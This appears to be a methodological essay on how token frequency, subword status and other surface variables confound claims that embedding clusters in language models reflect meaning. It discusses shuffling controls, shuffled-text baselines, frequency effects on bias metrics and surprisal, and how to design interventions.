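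Groups can be as small as two tokens. The researcher sorts the tokens by frequency and pairs neighbours, then looks at pairs of one animal and one tool that fall into different clusters. If only frequency matters, the animal is in cluster A about half the time. Chen and colleagues prove that testing with such pairs loses only a limited amount of statistical power when the other variables change smoothly with the confounder. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because a proof they cite shows that no test can control false positives for every continuous distribution and still detect real effects.

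Each shuffle should also give duplicates the same label, because *Dog* and *dog*, or 500 occurrences of one word, are not independent evidence about animals.

Repeating the analysis with different settings protects against a lucky choice, provided the researcher counts the attempts. With 20 independent settings and no real effect, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one gives p below 0.05. A researcher who reports the best score from 20 settings should also use the best score from those 20 settings for each shuffle.

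Repeating an analysis with different random seeds is not enough, because the result can depend much more on the settings. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted sparse features, each covering a group of tokens, to Pythia's output embeddings throughout training. In Pythia-160M, the share of features that persisted from the beginning of training to the end varied by about one percentage point between seeds, but ranged from under 1 percent to 83 percent between settings. A cluster that follows token frequency can also appear with every seed, so stability isn't evidence of meaning.

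### A test on output embeddings

He and colleagues also applied much of this procedure to word categories. They took 35 categories from WordNet, such as nouns for animals, and trained a linear classifier for each to distinguish its tokens from the rest of Pythia-160M's vocabulary. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on members and the accuracy on non-members, which is 0.5 for guessing. The median across categories rose from 0.50 before the language model was trained to 0.87 at the end of its training.

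For comparison, they trained classifiers on surface variables alone, on random sets of tokens with similar surface variables, and on labels shuffled within groups. The classifiers that used only surface variables recognized some categories well early in training, but classifiers that used the embeddings had a higher median score from step 512 of the language model's 143,000 training steps. By step 1,000, all 35 categories scored higher than 95 percent of the random sets and 95 percent of the shuffled labels.

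For 37 percent of the category tokens in the test data, the training data contained another form of the same word. Keeping all forms of a word in the same split lowered the final median to 0.84. One category, nouns for relations, fell to 0.50, because its 24 tokens came from only 14 words and the classifier had been recognizing those words rather than their shared category.

The controls do not account for grammar. WordNet sorts nouns and verbs into separate categories, so a classifier for animals can gain accuracy just by recognizing nouns. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), which compares nearest neighbours across models, addresses this by repeating its analysis with nouns only, and again with single-token words only. The classifier results also show that the categories can be decoded, but not that k-means would find them.

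### Training on shuffled text

Embeddings trained on shuffled text provide a different kind of baseline. Putting the words of a corpus in random order preserves each word's frequency but removes the information its neighbours carry about its meaning. Any structure in these embeddings must come from something other than meaning.

Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, repeated their comparison of Word2Vec, GloVe and FastText on shuffled Wikipedia. Shuffling gives words random neighbours, so all pairs of words should be about equally similar. Instead, words with more than about 10,000 occurrences had high cosine similarity with one another in all three methods. Similarity depended on frequency in all 78 combinations of training settings, and also when they measured it with Euclidean distance. The top two principal components of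 the Word2Vec vectors followed frequency even more clearly than in ordinary text.

This affects studies that use embeddings to measure social bias in texts. A common score for gender bias is a word's average cosine with female words minus its average cosine with male words. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) calculated this score from five versions of Wikipedia that they had shuffled, which removes any gender bias in context. Frequent words still scored as male in both Word2Vec and GloVe. They attribute this to male words being more common, with 11.8 million occurrences of *he* and 3.5 million of *she*, so the score partly measures whether a word is as frequent as *he*. A score calculated directly from how often words occur together had no clear dependence on frequency, though it leaned slightly male throughout.

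In the 2022 study, Valentini and colleagues also changed the frequency of *he* in ordinary text. They deleted random sentences containing it until 1 million, 100,000 or 10,000 occurrences remained, and compared its cosines with those of *she*. Although the remaining sentences used *he* in the same ways as before, the bias scores in GloVe changed sign and order. When *he* was rare enough, *war* and *battle* scored as more female than *hostess*, while *lioness* could score as more male than *wrestler*. Similar shifts appeared for *african* and *european* and for *rich* and *poor*. Valentini and colleagues recommend comparing groups of words with similar average frequencies, or duplicating documents until the frequencies balance.

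A shuffled baseline shows that frequency is enough to produce a pattern, but the size of that pattern can't simply be subtracted from the real result. Shuffled text has no differences in meaning to shape the vectors' main directions, so frequency may account for more of the variance than it does in a normal model.

The choice of what to shuffle also matters. Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017), in *Outta Control*, tested the claim that frequent words change meaning more slowly than rare ones. They shuffled short passages between decades, which kept the local contexts but removed historical change. Frequency correlated with measured change at −0.748 in the real data and −0.747 in the shuffled data. In a more detailed regression, frequency explained 67 percent of the variation in the real data and 56 percent in the shuffled data, so a smaller real effect may remain.

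Such baselines take a lot of compute for Transformers. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained several versions of RoBERTa, each on 64 GPUs for up to three days. They trained one version on words drawn at random according to frequency. After fine-tuning, it scored 18 points below the normal model on average across their accuracy-based language tasks. Another version, trained on text with the words shuffled within each sentence, scored only 3.3 points below. It can't serve as a baseline for frequency because words from the same sentence still occurred together in its training text. The models are public, and clustering the embeddings of the frequency-only version would show which groups arise without sentence context. A few groups might still reflect meaning, because the researchers kept multi-word names together.

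### Random clusters in a diffusion language model

Another way to test clusters is to see whether they help a model. *Denoising Hierarchical Representations* does this with a diffusion language model, which generates text by gradually removing noise from all positions at once. The model also predicts a cluster for each token, using 16 clusters that k-means found in another model's embeddings. These clusters improved the generated text at a given level of diversity. With every token assigned to one of 16 clusters at random, the model did no better than one without clusters.

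The study concludes that the clusters help because of their meaning, and it describes the random clusters as matched in every respect except semantics. The random clusters match the real ones in number, but not in size, token frequency or subword status. On one dataset, the real clusters contain between 848 and 4,210 tokens, while the random ones each contain about 1,900, typically give or take 50. The real clusters also separate punctuation, continuation pieces, function words and concrete nouns from one another, and the largest holds placeholder tokens that never occur in the text. Knowing that the next token is a continuation piece would help a model even if the clusters contained no other information.

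The control therefore shows that the model benefits from something in the real clusters, which could be grammar, frequency or subword status as well as meaning. Shuffling cluster assignments only among tokens with similar frequency and the same subword status would give a more closely matched control. Each shuffled cluster would keep its size, range of frequencies and share of word pieces. If the real clusters still helped the model more than the shuffled ones, those three properties could not explain the difference.

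### Surprisal and metaphor

Frequency can also explain apparent effects outside clustering. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives a word in its context, and researchers use it to estimate how unexpected the word is to people. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (Momen and Zarrieß, 2026) compared surprisal with human novelty ratings for 15,155 metaphorical uses of words.

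In the smallest Pythia model, surprisal agreed best with the novelty ratings after only 128 training steps, when it was almost identical to a word's rarity (its negative log frequency). The early peak therefore doesn't show that a barely trained model has more human-like expectations than a fully trained one. Rarity itself had a correlation of 0.63 with novelty, higher than surprisal reached at any point in training.

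These figures allow an estimate of how much surprisal adds when rarity stays fixed. If r(s,n), r(s,f) and r(f,n) are the correlations of surprisal with novelty, surprisal with rarity, and rarity with novelty, the partial correlation is

(r(s,n) − r(s,f) r(f,n)) / √((1 − r(s,f)²)(1 − r(f,n)²))

| | After 128 steps | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal and novelty | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Surprisal and rarity | 0.95 | 0.60 |
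| Surprisal and novelty, rarity fixed | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The last row is approximate because the inputs are rounded, but the early checkpoint no longer has a large advantage. A researcher who picks the layer or checkpoint where clusters best match human categories could make the same mistake if that is also where the clusters follow frequency most closely.

### Unknown training text

When a model's training text is unknown, researchers have to group tokens by estimated counts, which often agree well with the real ones. Momen and Zarrieß found the same trends with general estimates for English as with counts from Pythia's training data.

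However, even small errors in the counts can matter. Suppose a proxy puts 10 percent of the animal and tool tokens in the wrong frequency group, regardless of their meaning or cluster. The odds ratio within each group then rises from 1 to 2.9. Shuffling within these groups puts an average of about 126 animals in cluster A, with a standard deviation of 3.5. The real count of 140 therefore looks like strong evidence that the clusters reflect meaning, even though they still depend only on frequency.

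*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise in hot weather. In simulations of 120 days, controlling for people's rough ratings of the heat instead of the temperature left a false link between the two in 92 percent of cases. More data worsens the problem because the leftover link becomes easier to detect. With 30,000 observations, a number that vocabularies often match or exceed, the false positive rate was 25 percent instead of 5, even with weak correlations of 0.2 and fairly reliable measurements.

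The best solution is to use a model with public training data. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) takes its frequency groups from Pythia's training data, and *Infini-gram* (2024) describes an index for counting strings in trillion-token collections. For other models, a researcher can compare several frequency proxies or deliberately add random errors to the counts. If the apparent effect of meaning grows as the errors grow, errors already in the counts may have caused part of it.

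Rare tokens have the least reliable counts, so *The Direction of Ignorance* keeps only the most frequent 70 percent of each vocabulary. In a study of clusters, this filter would also remove many of the tokens most affected by representation degeneration.

The counts should also be for the same units as the vectors. *FreqBLiMP* (2026), a grammar test with controlled word frequencies, counts *walks*, *walked* and *walking* separately because a common verb can have a rare form.

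### Too few matches, or too much control

Each additional variable splits the tokens into smaller groups. Ten frequency ranges, three kinds of subword status and four patterns of capitalization make 120 groups, so a category of 60 tokens would average half a token per group. When a group was empty, He and colleagues loosened the match, which kept more tokens but made the comparison less exact. *FreqBLiMP* instead uses three frequency ranges, chosen to be clearly separate but still contain enough words.

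Even large groups can contain little usable evidence. If the researcher pairs the 400 animal and tool tokens by frequency, only about 14 of the 200 pairs have an animal and a tool in different clusters. If cluster A contained every frequent token and no rare ones, there would be no such pairs. Shuffling within groups would then never change the number of animals in A, so p would always be 1. This result would not rule out a role for meaning, because the data would contain no comparison that could reveal one.

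Matching on frequency can also remove real effects of meaning. A token's meaning partly determines its frequency, which can in turn affect its vector. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* points out that the correlations can be identical whether a variable confounds a relationship or transmits it. A test within frequency groups therefore shows only whether clusters follow meaning beyond what frequency explains. A cluster of function words that fails this test may still be a natural grammatical group.

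The risk is greater for variables taken from the vectors themselves. He and colleagues matched tokens by the length of their embeddings as well as by frequency. If length partly reflects meaning, matching on it makes their test stricter than necessary.

### What an intervention adds

Matching controls only the variables that a researcher has recorded. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that frequency varies with other properties of tokens, such as length, so a difference between frequency groups may not be due to frequency. Changing the frequency of chosen words and retraining the model, as in the experiment with *he*, largely avoids this problem. But the change rarely affects only the chosen words. Deleting sentences with *he* also slightly reduced occurrences of *she*.

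A researcher could test a cluster with a similar experiment, starting with names of animals and tools that are equally frequent. The researcher would pick half of the words in each category, delete nine tenths of the sentences containing them, and train the model again. If the animals stayed with animals and the tools with tools, the clusters would follow meaning despite the difference in frequency. If the words that became rare moved into a cluster together, the drop in frequency would have caused the change, either directly or by leaving the model fewer sentences from which to learn what those words mean.

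The tokenizer's vocabulary cutoff provides a natural experiment for subword status. The last pieces to fit into the vocabulary become tokens but are otherwise very similar to the first ones left out. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) uses the jump in a model's predictions at this cutoff to estimate the effect of being a token. The estimate applies to pieces near the cutoff and may not hold for very common ones.

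Whether the model uses a grouping is a separate causal question. He et al. examined the choice between *is* and *are* after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". They reconstructed Pythia-1B's final output embeddings from their sparse features and applied the reconstructed embeddings to hidden states from early in training. Removing eight features lowered accuracy from 90 to 49 percent, about the level of guessing, while removing random features of similar strength and frequency of use left it at 93 percent. The choice therefore depended on those eight features. But the experiment combined hidden states and output embeddings from different stages of training, so it doesn't show that the finished model makes the choice in the same way.
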